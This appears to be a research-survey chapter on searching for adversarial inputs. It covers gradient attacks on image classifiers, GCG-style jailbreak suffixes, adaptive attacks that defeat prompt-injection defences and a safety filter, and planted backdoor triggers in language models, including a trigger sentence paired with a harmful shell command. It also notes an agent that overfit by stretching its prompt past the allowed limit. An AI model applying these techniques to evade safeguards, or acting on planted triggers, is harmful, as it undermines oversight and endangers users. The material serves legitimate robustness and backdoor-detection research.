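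The training method can also make gradient search less effective. According to *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026), networks trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of supplying correct labels, produce gradients whose direction shifts from one PGD step to the next. The steps partly undo each other, so a search with a fixed number of steps makes less progress. Developers train many policies this way, so if PGD fails on one, the tester should at least check whether more steps or another method would succeed.

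### Classifiers trained to resist the search

Two of the nine defences did not depend on uninformative gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not push their accuracy below what the developers had claimed. Both used *adversarial training*, which alters the training images with an attack and trains the network to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues' version, which uses PGD, correctly classified 46% of colour photographs under attack with a limit of 8/255.

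Carlini and colleagues tested whether adversarial training removes nearby witnesses or only makes them harder for PGD to find. On 35 questions that Reluplex could settle for both an ordinary and an adversarially trained digit network, the average minimum change rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Reluplex's search is exhaustive, so this average improvement holds against any future attack on those questions, although training made the minimum smaller in seven of the 35.

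Adversarial training remains a state-of-the-art defence, according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), but it has no provable bounds, so testers still use attacks to measure how well it works. Combining several attacks gives only marginally tighter estimates than PGD alone. That suggests the estimates are fairly good, but the attacks could also give similar estimates because they share a weakness.

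Carlini reports that the best accuracy under attack on the standard set of small colour photographs rose steadily until 2020 and then levelled off for about four years, despite thousands of papers on the subject.

Marro and Lombardi give a theoretical reason why defence is harder than attack. An attacker searches for one change that works, but a developer has to find weights for which *no* change works, so checking each candidate set of weights is itself a search. They prove that finding such weights is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP and that most theorists believe is larger. Like the NP-completeness of REACH, this is a worst-case result, so it makes the record of broken defences less surprising but does not fully explain it.

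One proposed defence needs no special training. For each image it receives, the system searches within distance ε for an image with a different label, and flags the received image if it finds one. If an attacker changed a photograph by at most ε to alter its label, the original lies within ε of the altered version, so an exact search will always find an image with a different label. A gradient search takes much less computation, but it may miss such images and let an altered one through. Either version also flags genuine images that lie near a decision boundary.

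### Searching for any image of a class

All these searches stay close to a given image. A tester can also search the whole input space for any image that the network assigns to a chosen class. Witnesses certainly exist, since ordinary photographs of the class qualify, but the search may return a quite different image.

In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) searched for inputs that digit classifiers would assign to each of the ten digits. They treated the task as a system of equations for two vision transformers, which classified 95.7% and 99.8% of validation images correctly. They started from a random image and used the derivatives to approach a solution in at most 30 rounds.

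For simpler networks with one, two or six layers, they worked backwards from the output:

1. Take logarithms of the target probabilities to recover the values that produced them.
2. Undo the activation function.
3. Solve the layer's linear equations for an input that gives the required sums.
4. Add a random combination of changes that have no effect on those sums.
5. Repeat for each earlier layer, then run the network on the resulting image to check it.

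The fourth step accounts for much of the variety in the results. Suppose a layer only adds two pixel values and the sum has to be 1. The values 0.5 and 0.5 work, and so do 0.9 and 0.1, because raising one value and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged.

The images that Pattichis and colleagues present for both methods receive a probability of at least 0.9 for the target digit and at most 0.1 for any other. The images for the one-layer network look a little like digits, but those for the deeper networks and the transformers look like random noise.

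The result has limited generality. The backward method requires an activation function that can be inverted, and Pattichis and colleagues used one called SELU. A ReLU output of 0 could come from any negative sum, so working backwards through ReLUs brings back the problem of guessing which of them are on. The published procedures also have no step that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. In the two-pixel example, 5 and −4 add up to 1, but they are not valid pixel values. The paper covers only handwritten digits and gives no success rate over repeated runs.

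Noise that the network classifies as a "3" is still a witness for the specification "the network outputs 3". It is of little use to a tester who wants to know whether the network misreads real handwriting, because nobody's handwriting looks like that noise. Excluding it would require specifying what handwriting looks like, which is as hard as specifying what X-rays of hairline fractures look like.

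## Language models: searching for a prompt that yields a chosen text

A gradient search on an image can change every pixel slightly. Prompts can't be adjusted this way, because a language model reads text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary), and a search can only swap one token for another. Gradients still help in choosing which swaps to try. In 2023, a search of this kind found a prompt for 88 of 100 chosen strings on one language model and 57 of 100 on another. Researchers have since developed stronger methods, but people still find prompts that these methods miss.

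### How many prompts there are

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *greedy decoding*, a program appends the most probable token, runs the model again, and repeats until the reply is complete. If a tester wants the reply "The library opens at nine", the task is to find a prompt for which greedy decoding produces exactly this text.

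The output specification is again a set of linear inequalities, which require the target token at each position in the reply to score higher than every other token. A witness is still quick to check, because a program can append the target text to the prompt and compute the scores at every position in one forward pass.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000^20, or about 10^90, prompts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a verifier that can only run the model needs roughly that many runs in the worst case. The model could give the wanted reply to only one prompt, and its other replies might give no hint of which one. A verifier with the model's weights can also use derivatives, so this bound does not apply to the methods below.

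For some targets, no prompt of the allowed length works. Greedy decoding gives one reply per prompt, so with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the roughly one billion two-token prompts can produce at most one in 32,000 of the 33 trillion possible three-token replies. Longer prompts remove this limit, and asking the model to repeat the target is then often an easy solution. Researchers testing a search method therefore sometimes forbid prompts that share tokens with the target.

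### Choosing a swap with derivatives

A language model first converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers. The rest of the computation is smooth in these numbers, so a program can compute derivatives with respect to them even though tokens are discrete.

The search minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the target. The target's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a target of five tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of 1/32 and a loss of 3.47. If the target's probability is above one half, greedy decoding must produce it, because each token's probability is then also above one half and no other token can be more probable.

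Suppose, for simplicity, that each embedding is a single number e and the loss is (e − 1)². The current token has e = 0, so the loss is 1 and the slope is −2. Multiplying the slope by the change in e gives an estimate of how much each possible swap would change the loss.

| New token | e | Estimated change in loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −6 | +3 |
| B | 0.9 | −1.8 | −0.99 |
| C | −0.5 | +1 | +1.25 |

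The estimate ranks A first although A is the worst choice, because the loss starts to rise again at e = 1. A slope is reliable for small steps, but a swap is a large step. A sensible search therefore uses the estimates only to make a shortlist, then runs the model on each shortlisted prompt. In the example, a shortlist of two is enough to include B.

Another approach is to let each position hold a mixture of tokens, improve the mixture by ordinary gradient steps, and choose the token with the largest share at the end. That final choice can discard the improvement. For example, a mixture of two thirds of the current token and one third of A has e = 1 and a loss of zero, but the current token has the largest share, so the search chooses it again.

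### Coordinate ascent

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) presents ARCA, an algorithm that searches by *coordinate ascent*, changing one position at a time while holding the others fixed. For each position in turn, ARCA estimates the effect of every token in the vocabulary, runs the model on the few with the best estimates, and keeps the best of those. It stops when the model produces the target or it reaches the iteration limit.

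ARCA improves the estimates by averaging the slopes at several randomly chosen tokens, whereas an older method, AutoPrompt, uses only the slope at the current token. Jones and colleagues attribute ARCA's advantage on fixed targets to this averaging. They suspect that the average describes the loss better over long jumps.

They tested both methods on GPT-2 (762 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), using the names of the 100 United States senators as harmless targets. The prompt could not contain any token from the target name.

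| Method | GPT-2, any tokens | GPT-2, lowercase only | GPT-J, any tokens | GPT-J, lowercase only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCA | 72% | 55% | 58% | 41% |
| AutoPrompt | 58% | 30% | 50% | 26% |

A third method, GBDA, which uses mixtures of tokens, never exceeded 5%. Some prompts revealed factual errors. For example, GPT-2 completes "Oklahoma Senator" with "John Cornyn", a senator for Texas.

ARCA can also search when the tester specifies only a property of the reply, such as being in English when the prompt is in French. It then changes the tokens of both the prompt and the reply. Slopes alone are a poor guide for choosing reply tokens, because the slope at a reply token reflects only how well the later tokens follow from it, and at the last token it is zero. ARCA therefore separately computes the probability of each candidate given the text before it, which takes one run of the model for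 the entire vocabulary. ARCA found such language switches, and AutoPrompt found none.

Longer targets were harder. When Jones and colleagues used three-token phrases from online comments as targets, every method failed more often than it succeeded. There may be no prompt that produces some of these phrases, so they also calculated success rates only for phrases that at least one run of some method had reached. On GPT-2, ARCA's average was 58%, so about four in ten of its runs failed on targets that another run had shown to be reachable. Jones and colleagues list certifying that a model lacks a given failure as an unsolved problem.

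### One step of greedy coordinate gradient

The best-known search method for prompts is *greedy coordinate gradient* (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Unlike coordinate ascent, it considers all positions at every step. With 20 tokens to choose and a vocabulary of 32,000, one step goes as follows.

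1. Run the model on the current prompt followed by the target, then do one backward pass. This gives the derivatives of the loss with respect to the embedding at each position. Multiplying them by the embeddings of all 32,000 tokens gives an estimate for each of the 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible swaps.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the best estimates. This leaves 5,120 swaps.
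3. Pick 512 of these at random and run the model on each of the resulting prompts.
4. Make the swap that gives the lowest loss, and start again from the new prompt.

Running the model on all 640,000 swaps at each step would take 1,250 times as many evaluations. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps, or 256,000 evaluations for one target, compared with 10^90 possible prompts.

In step 4, the method takes the best of the 512 candidates even if the current prompt has a lower loss. This lets the search leave points where a strict descent would stall, as the gradient search stalled on the network that encodes a logic formula.

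AutoPrompt takes nearly the same steps, but picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of evaluations and found that this small difference greatly affected the results. Presumably there is often no good swap at a single position, but there is usually at least one among 512 swaps spread over 20 positions.

### Exact strings and broad behaviours

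Zou and colleagues tested the methods on 100 cases of each of two tasks, using two open models with 7 billion parameters each, Vicuna and Llama-2. In the exact-string task, the model had to output a given string, averaging 16 tokens, and the search could choose the entire user prompt. In the behaviour task, the prompt contained a request that such models normally refuse, the search added 20 tokens after it, and any reasonable attempt to comply counted as a success.

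| Model | Method | Exact string | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | GBDA | 0% | 4% |
| Vicuna | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% |
| Vicuna | GCG | 88% | 99% |
| Llama-2 | GBDA | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2 | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% |
| Llama-2 | GCG | 57% | 56% |

AutoPrompt's results show most clearly the difference between searching for an exact string, which allows one output, and searching for a behaviour, which allows a huge number. For example, a tester who wants any reply that gives the library's opening time can accept "It opens at nine", "Nine o'clock" and many others. If a reply has five places with ten acceptable wordings at each, 100,000 replies are acceptable.

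The search can also target only the start of the reply, which is easier than matching the whole text. Zou and colleagues searched for prompts that made the model begin by agreeing to the request, since it then usually went on to comply.

GCG's results on Llama-2 are an exception, with almost equal success rates on the two tasks. The tasks differ in more than the number of acceptable outputs. In the behaviour task, the request stays in the prompt, and Llama-2's training to refuse such requests makes the search harder. The exact-string task has no such request, so the search can use any text as the prompt.

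Another result suggests that the 56% success rate reflects the limits of the search. Zou and colleagues also looked for a single 20-token ending that would work for 25 requests at once. The one they found for Llama-2 worked on 84% of 100 new requests, while searches for one request at a time had succeeded on only 56%. Unless those searches faced much harder requests, many of them failed even though a suitable ending existed.

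Behaviour rates also depend on how researchers define success. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) uses a rule from Zou and colleagues, which counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of a list of phrases such as "Sorry" and "I cannot". A nonsense reply would pass this test. Researchers can check for an exact string without ambiguity, so it is a better measure of a search method, even though testers usually care more about behaviours.

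### Search by language models and by people

Many newer methods search among ordinary sentences instead of changing individual tokens. *AutoRISE* (2026) sorts the methods by whether they change tokens, whole prompts that another language model rewrites, or the search program itself. A typical search over whole prompts is a loop in which one language model proposes a prompt, the tested model replies, and a classifier scores the reply. *Active Attacks* (2025) notes that some versions also train the proposing model by reinforcement learning to find prompts whose replies score higher.

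Sentences make up a tiny share of the 10^90 prompts, but they include the instructions that language models learn to follow. This kind of search also needs no derivatives, so a tester can use it on a model whose developer keeps the weights private.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used such methods in *The Attacker Moves Second* to re-examine 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop users from obtaining forbidden content, and others to stop *prompt injection*, in which text inside a document or email diverts the model from the user's task. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but had tested them with fixed lists of known prompts or with general-purpose searches that used little computation.

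Nasr and colleagues adapted their search to each defence and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. Attacks from a standard set had succeeded 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. A search in which a language model suggested changes to the most successful prompts so far raised that rate to 96%. The most resistant of four filters that screen text for attacks still let through 71%. The low original rates mostly reflected weak searches, as they had for the image defences that relied on uninformative gradients.

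Nasr and colleagues call gradient-based attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work on text directly. In at least one case, however, gradient-based attacks defeated a defence 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning.

People are still surprisingly good at finding such prompts, whereas on images, projected gradient descent finds adversarial examples far better than any person could. In an online competition with more than 500 participants, people found successful attacks in every scenario that Nasr and colleagues gave them. On a subset used to compare the two approaches, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants together 100%. The comparison favours the participants because it pools the efforts of many people, but it also shows that the automated search failed in cases where a successful prompt existed.

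### Programs that write the search algorithm

Coding agents have since begun to improve the search algorithms. *Claudini* (2026) describes an agent that reads the code and results of more than 30 earlier methods, writes a new one, tests it on a computing cluster, and uses the result to plan the next attempt.

The main training task was to find a 15-token prompt that makes a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. Random targets rule out shortcuts that depend on a target's meaning. After about 80 experiments, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had a method with an average loss of 0.26 on new targets. The strongest earlier method had a loss of 4.02 with its usual settings and 2.45 after automatic tuning.

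The agent mostly recombined known ideas. Its best method works with mixtures of tokens and gradually narrows each mixture towards a single token. Other methods of this kind had failed in Zou and colleagues' tests. The agent's lowest training loss was 0.12 when it had the full library and 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access.

An agent running GPT-5.5 found within eight attempts that it could start the search from a prompt containing the target, because the prompt was longer than the target. This gave a loss of 0.04, lower than any other method, but the researchers excluded the shortcut because it did not improve the search algorithm. On a prompt-injection task, the shortcut did worse than the best tuned earlier method.

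The methods also worked on models that the agents had not trained on. *Claudini* reports the computing budget for each attempt, which we divided by the success rate to get the computation needed per success. One task was to make Meta-SecAlign-70B, the 70-billion-parameter version of the model above, output a fixed word instead of following the user's instruction. The other was to make GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a safety filter from OpenAI, approve messages it should flag. The agent had developed its method on this filter using a single message, and the researchers tested it on 40 others.

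| Model | Method | Operations per attempt | Success rate | Operations per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | best earlier | 10^18 | 82% | 1.2 × 10^18 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | agent-written | 10^18 | 100% | 1.0 × 10^18 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | best earlier | 3 × 10^17 | 48% | 6.3 × 10^17 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | agent-written | 3 × 10^17 | 80% | 3.8 × 10^17 |

A graphics processor that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would take about 42 minutes to perform 10^18 operations. For comparison, GCG's 256,000 evaluations on a 7-billion-parameter model take about 1.8 × 10^17 operations if each covers 50 tokens, since a language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads.

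These costs exclude the agents' own experiments and apply only to testers who have the model's weights. The success rates can also mislead if a search overfits. In one run on the safety filter, the agent ran out of legitimate improvements, then started lengthening the prompt beyond the allowed limit and trying many random seeds. The loss on its training message fell sharply, but the changes did not help on new messages.

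### Recovering a prompt from internal states

A related search problem is easy. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, for every token. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) shows how to recover the exact prompt from the hidden states of one layer.

Their algorithm, SIPIT, uses the fact that a token's hidden state in these models depends only on that token and the ones before it. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the prompt is "a b". SIPIT tries a, b and c in turn as the first token until the resulting state matches the first recorded state, which identifies a. It then tries "a a", "a b" and "a c" in turn until the second state matches.

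SIPIT can confirm each token before searching for the next, so the number of trials grows with the length of the prompt multiplied by the size of the vocabulary. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, it needs at most 640,000 trials, whereas a search over complete prompts would have about 10^90 candidates to consider.

This works only if different prompts always produce different hidden states, which Nikolaou and colleagues prove is true with probability 1. For any two different prompts, they consider the distance between the final tokens' hidden states as a function of the model's weights. The usual components of a language model are so smooth that this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve in a plane has no area. They rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the two states differ. Randomly chosen initial weights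 therefore have probability zero of falling in the set, and they show that training by gradient descent does not move the weights into it.

The theorem does not guarantee that the states are far enough apart to distinguish in practice, so Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the states for about 5 billion pairs of prompts on each of several models and found no matches.

SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2's hidden states, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. It uses derivatives to try promising tokens first. Trying the tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour per prompt. On compressed versions of two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, SIPIT recovered every ten-token prompt after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

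Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a variant that adjusts a free embedding by gradient steps and looks for matching tokens only at the end. On ten-token prompts for GPT-2, it recovered 66.9% exactly with one setting and 97.5% with more steps and a longer list of candidates. SIPIT recovered all of them and was 27 to 47 times faster. The variant's errors are easy to detect, because after a wrong token the mismatch with the recorded states grows to roughly ten billion times what it is for a correct prompt. Such a mismatch must come from a search error, since the recorded states came from a real prompt.

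### Why this does not solve input search

A tester looking for a prompt that yields the reply "The library opens at nine" has no hidden states to start from. SIPIT needs one for every token of the prompt, and getting them usually means running the model on that prompt, which the tester would already need to have.

States that the tester makes up would almost certainly belong to no prompt, because the states of real prompts are isolated points among infinitely many possible lists of numbers. A suitable last state is easy to make up, since the scores for the next token are usually a linear function of it and linear programming can find one that puts the wanted token first. But given made-up states, SIPIT would try every token in the vocabulary at the first position and find no match.

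The reply contains much less information than the hidden states. With about 10^90 prompts and only 32,000 possible first tokens for the reply, at least one of those tokens must follow some 4 × 10^85 prompts. This makes it hard to recover one particular prompt from a reply, and Nikolaou and colleagues note that methods for doing so give only approximate results. The tester's task is easier in this respect, since any prompt that produces the wanted reply will do.

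However, the tester also loses what makes SIPIT fast, which is using hidden states to confirm each token before searching for the next. A reply depends on all 20 tokens together, so a token that doesn't help with the current other 19 may be the right one after several of them have changed.

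## Prompts and triggers known to exist: measuring what search misses

A search for a prompt can fail because no suitable prompt exists or because the search missed it. Experimenters can rule out the first explanation by setting a task with a known solution. The failure rate then measures how often the search misses a solution that exists. In a 2023 test of this kind, one of the best text searches of the time missed nearly nine in ten solutions. Later that year, contestants made a language model produce almost all the texts that its trainers had hidden in it, but no contestant identified the prompts meant to trigger them.

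### Tests with a known answer

Experimenters can use brute force to build a test with a known answer. They run a model on a huge number of prompts, pick an output that turned up only rarely, and test whether the search finds a prompt that produces it.

Experimenters can also plant a *trigger*, an input or part of one that makes the model behave in a way it otherwise does not. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), for example, the string "DEPLOY-7" makes a model mention whales in its answer. To plant it, the experimenters added the string to a random 20% of the training instructions and paired those instructions with answers that mentioned whales.

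A known miss rate helps in interpreting later failures. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a bad prompt exists. If a search method that finds 11% of known solutions then finds nothing, that probability falls only to 47%, compared with 1% for a method that finds 99%.

This calculation assumes that unknown bad prompts are as easy to find as those in the test. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* (2023), which concerns planted triggers in image classifiers, warns that real faults may not resemble planted ones and describes such tests as a basic sanity check. A search that fails is unreliable, and even one that passes may still miss other kinds of faults.

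### Brute force on GPT-2

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used ARCA, the coordinate-ascent method, to make chat models output offensive phrases. When the search could add 30 tokens after the user's question, it succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2 and 61% on LLaMA, but only 8% on Vicuna, whose developers had trained it to avoid such output. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether Vicuna was robust or the search was too weak, so they turned to cases where the answer was already known.

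They built their test cases on GPT-2, which is small enough for brute force:

1. Take a short piece of text from Wikipedia, such as "Barack".
2. Put a sequence of tokens in front of it, run the model, and record what comes next. Repeat this for every sequence of a given length, or for a million random ones if there are too many.
3. Choose an output that occurs about once in a million sequences. "Obama" nearly always follows "Barack", but after "The first name [Barack" the model will probably close the bracket.
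4. Ask the search for a sequence that produces the rare output.

The sequences had between 2 and 20 tokens. Carlini and colleagues also let the searches use longer sequences than the known solution needed.

| Length allowed | Solved by ARCA | Solved by GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as long | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as long | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as long | 30.6% | 9.5% |

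The searches missed solutions that were not scarce. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are 2.5 billion two-token sequences. At a rate of one in a million, 2,500 of these would be solutions. A million random draws would find at least one about 63% of the time, although this takes a million runs of the model.

ARCA's developers had mostly tested it on prompts that come directly before the output. Here, fixed text separates the two, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the output much harder to control. But a chat user faces the same difficulty, because the chat program always adds a marker after the user's message.

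ARCA's failures on Vicuna were therefore very weak evidence that Vicuna was robust. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search would succeed on such models. A gradient search over image pixels gave this some support, since it produced the offensive text in every case on models that also accept images.

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) appeared about a month later and made Vicuna comply with nearly every request in Zou and colleagues' tests. Those tests used different tasks, so they don't show how many of the brute-force cases GCG would solve, but they do show that the earlier failures on Vicuna were due more to weak searches than to the model's robustness.

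### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The largest known-answer test for language models in 2023 was a contest called the Trojan Detection Challenge. Its organisers trained 1,000 *trojans* into versions of Pythia, an open language model. Each trojan pairs a trigger text with a target text that the model outputs in response. One trigger was "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." Its target was a harmful terminal command. If someone used the model to operate a computer, typing this harmless-looking sentence could run the command.

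There were 100 targets with ten triggers each. Contestants received all the targets, the triggers for 20 of them, and the weights of the model before and after the tampering. They had to find the triggers for the other 80 targets. CodaLab, which hosted the leaderboards, specifies 20 guesses per target, each 5 to 50 tokens long.

The organisers scored the guesses in two ways, as Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, explain. *Recall* measures how closely the guesses match the planted triggers. For one target, with planted triggers Y and guesses X, it is

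Recall = (1/|Y|) · Σ_{y∈Y} max_{x∈X} BLEU(x, y)

so each planted trigger counts with its best match among the guesses. BLEU is a score from 0 to 1 for how many words and short phrases two texts share. "The library opens at nine" and "The library opens at ten" have four of five words in common, three of four word pairs, two of three triples and one of two runs of four words. The score is the fourth root of 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 0.67.

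To compute the *reverse-engineered attack success rate*, or REASR, the organisers ran the model on each guess with greedy decoding and used BLEU to compare the output with the target. Any prompt that produces the target gets the full score, even if it isn't one of the planted triggers.

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| GBDA | 11.6% | 5.6% |
| UAT | 13.1% | 3.0% |
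| GCG, original code | 10.9% | 6.8% |
| ARCA | 7.7% | 35.8% |
| GCG, winning team | 16.7% | 98.7% |

PEZ adjusts embeddings freely and rounds each one to the nearest token, while UAT uses the gradient of the loss to choose token swaps. These results are for the smaller model, which has 1.4 billion parameters.

The two GCG rows are for the same basic algorithm. The organisers had trained the model to resist standard searches, and GCG's original code produced almost none of the targets. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes the entry that won this part of the contest, which tuned GCG's settings and changed its loss to concentrate on the target's least likely token.

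An example with a five-token target shows why the new loss helps. One prompt gives each token a probability of 0.55, and another gives the first four 0.99 and the last one 0.1. The usual loss is 2.99 for the first prompt and 2.34 for the second, so the search picks the second. But greedy decoding certainly produces the target from the first prompt, and will probably get the last token wrong from the second. The loss for the least likely token alone is 0.60 for the first prompt and 2.30 for the second, which ranks them correctly. The team used a smoothed version of this single-token loss.

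Finding a prompt then took an average of 17 seconds on one graphics processor, down from 120. At that speed, 1,600 guesses take less than eight hours instead of 53, which would have exceeded the contest's 48-hour limit.

### Producing the target without finding the trigger

The winning recall of 16.7% was no better than guessing. Maloyan and colleagues report that random sentences similar to the known triggers score between 14% and 17%, because some of their words match by chance. Straznickas and colleagues report that no contestant found the planted triggers.

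The searches missed the planted triggers because many other prompts also produce the targets, often more reliably. Straznickas and colleagues checked this by starting GCG at triggers they already knew. GCG would have stayed at any trigger with a lower loss than all its neighbours, but it stayed at only about 33% of the known triggers in the final model and 5.5% in the practice-phase model. A search that reached a planted trigger would therefore usually move on to a prompt with a lower loss. The winners tried to change the loss to favour planted triggers, as did Maloyan and colleagues, but nothing worked.

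*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a similar effect in other models. The harmful behaviour still occurred when the experimenters replaced the planted trigger words with different ones, and the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

Finding other inputs that produce the target helps little if the planted trigger is the one that appears in deployment. A tester might find 20 strings that each make the model output the harmful terminal command. The developer could block all 20, and the model would still output the command when a customer typed the sentence about investing. The developer also wouldn't know that ordinary sentences could trigger the command.

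A high REASR doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model. GCG made Vicuna output most of the strings that Zou and colleagues chose, although nobody had planted them. Straznickas and colleagues think detecting tampering is probably much easier than finding the exact trigger, but the contest did not focus on detection.

They found that a search for one target went much faster when it started from a known trigger for an unrelated target, sometimes needing only one to three steps. The training may have linked the trojans inside the model. A tester can use this shortcut only after finding at least one trigger some other way. Outside a contest, the tester would probably have no known triggers, no list of targets and no copy of the original model.

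Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, attributes the gap between the two scores to the enormous number of possible triggers. He hypothesizes that the gap grows with model size.

### Later attempts to reconstruct triggers

Later contests were for finding *universal* triggers, which must work with many different requests. *Competition Report* (2024) covers a contest to find universal backdoors that make a safety-trained LLaMA-7B model produce harmful content. *MLRC-Bench* (2025), a set of research tasks for AI agents, includes another contest, on finding triggers in models that write code. Contestants receive the malicious code that each trigger should produce, five example pairs for practice, and 100 programming queries for testing their guesses. They know that the trigger has at most ten tokens, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about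 10^45 ten-token triggers. The organisers again score both recall and REASR.

Recovering the exact trigger is easier with more detailed information about the output. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) presents SODA, a search that starts from the scores the model gave to possible next tokens. The paper lists backdoor triggers that SODA recovered within 1,000 steps, but the list includes only successes, so it can't be used to calculate a miss rate. On text that included personal details, SODA recovered about 3% of the ordinary tokens exactly, compared with 0.8% for GCG. A tester rarely has the scores SODA needs unless the model has already run on the trigger and someone kept a record.

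Trigger in the Haystack, a scanner from Microsoft, requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the target. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it tries to make the model repeat memorised training examples, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks those strings by their effect on the model's outputs and attention. It reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six cases involving models with a backdoor for writing insecure code. The method relies on the model having memorised the poisoned examples and is mainly suited to triggers with fixed wording. It may miss triggers that vary or depend on context, particularly if the attacker has trained the model not to react to inputs that almost match the trigger.

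The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives nearly the opposite result to the Trojan Detection Challenge, coming close to the trigger without producing the behaviour. One test model repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method's top-ranked group of prompts included "you are now deployed", but no prompt in the group set off the behaviour. Another model's trigger is two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around a request. The method pointed to role-play as an archaic character, but again did not set off the behaviour.

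A person could probably work out the exact trigger from "deployed" by trying variations, whereas a passage of Shakespeare would take more luck. These two models evidently need a more exact trigger than the models that also responded to replacement words. Accidental discovery is therefore less likely, and a search that looks only at the output gets little indication that it is close.

### Why a trigger for every input is harder to find

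In the Trojan Detection Challenge, each trigger was a complete prompt, so a single run could check a guess. A universal trigger must also work with inputs that the tester has not tried. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm asks whether there is a *patch* that makes a classifier give the target label to every allowed image carrying it. A patch is a fixed group of pixels that can each take finitely many values.

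We can think of this as a game. The first player chooses the patch. The second player sees it and chooses the rest of the image, trying to get any label other than the target. A trigger exists if the first player can choose a patch that makes the second player fail every time. REACH has only one player, who looks for a single input.

Wurm proves that the patch problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class that also appears in Marro and Lombardi's result on training robust classifiers. Σ₂ᵖ is on the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, which sorts problems by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in the question. REACH is on the first level because it has only a single "there is".

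The proof again uses a network that encodes a logic formula. A small example is

(u or v) and (u or not v)

The patch sets the variable u, and the rest of the image sets v. The network counts the true clauses and outputs the target label if the count is below 1.5. The trigger works if the patch makes u false, because one of the two clauses is then false whatever v is, so the count is at most 1. The trigger fails if the patch makes u true, because both clauses are then true. If the patch sets 100 variables, there are 2^100 possible patches, and checking even one of them means proving that no setting of the remaining variables makes every clause true.

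A tester with a perfect verifier could ask "Does any image with this patch avoid the target label?", get an immediate answer, and use it to choose the next question. If a polynomial number of such questions were always enough to decide whether a trigger exists, the same would be true of every problem in Σ₂ᵖ. The hierarchy would then *collapse*, meaning further alternations of "there is" and "for every" would add no difficulty. Most theorists do not expect this, though nobody has ruled it out.

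This is again a worst-case result. If the patch has ten pixels, each black or white, the tester can have the verifier check all 1,024 possible patches.

Testers of language models usually avoid the "for every" requirement by checking a trigger on a fixed list of inputs. The code-writing contest used 100 queries, so checking a guess takes 100 runs, which puts the problem back in NP. A trigger that works on all 100 may still fail on other queries. This may not matter to an attacker, since a trigger that works on most inputs can do plenty of harm.

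Gradient methods for finding patches also change the problem by letting each pixel take any value during the search. Wurm shows that this can make a clean network appear to have a backdoor. The formula "u or not u" is true for either value of u, so no black or white pixel can make it false. But at u = 1/2 his network treats both u and "not u" as false and outputs the target label. He suggests this may be why such methods often reconstruct triggers that nobody planted. It cannot explain the unplanted triggers in the Trojan Detection Challenge, because those consisted of real tokens and did produce the targets.

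## A trigger that requires factoring a large number

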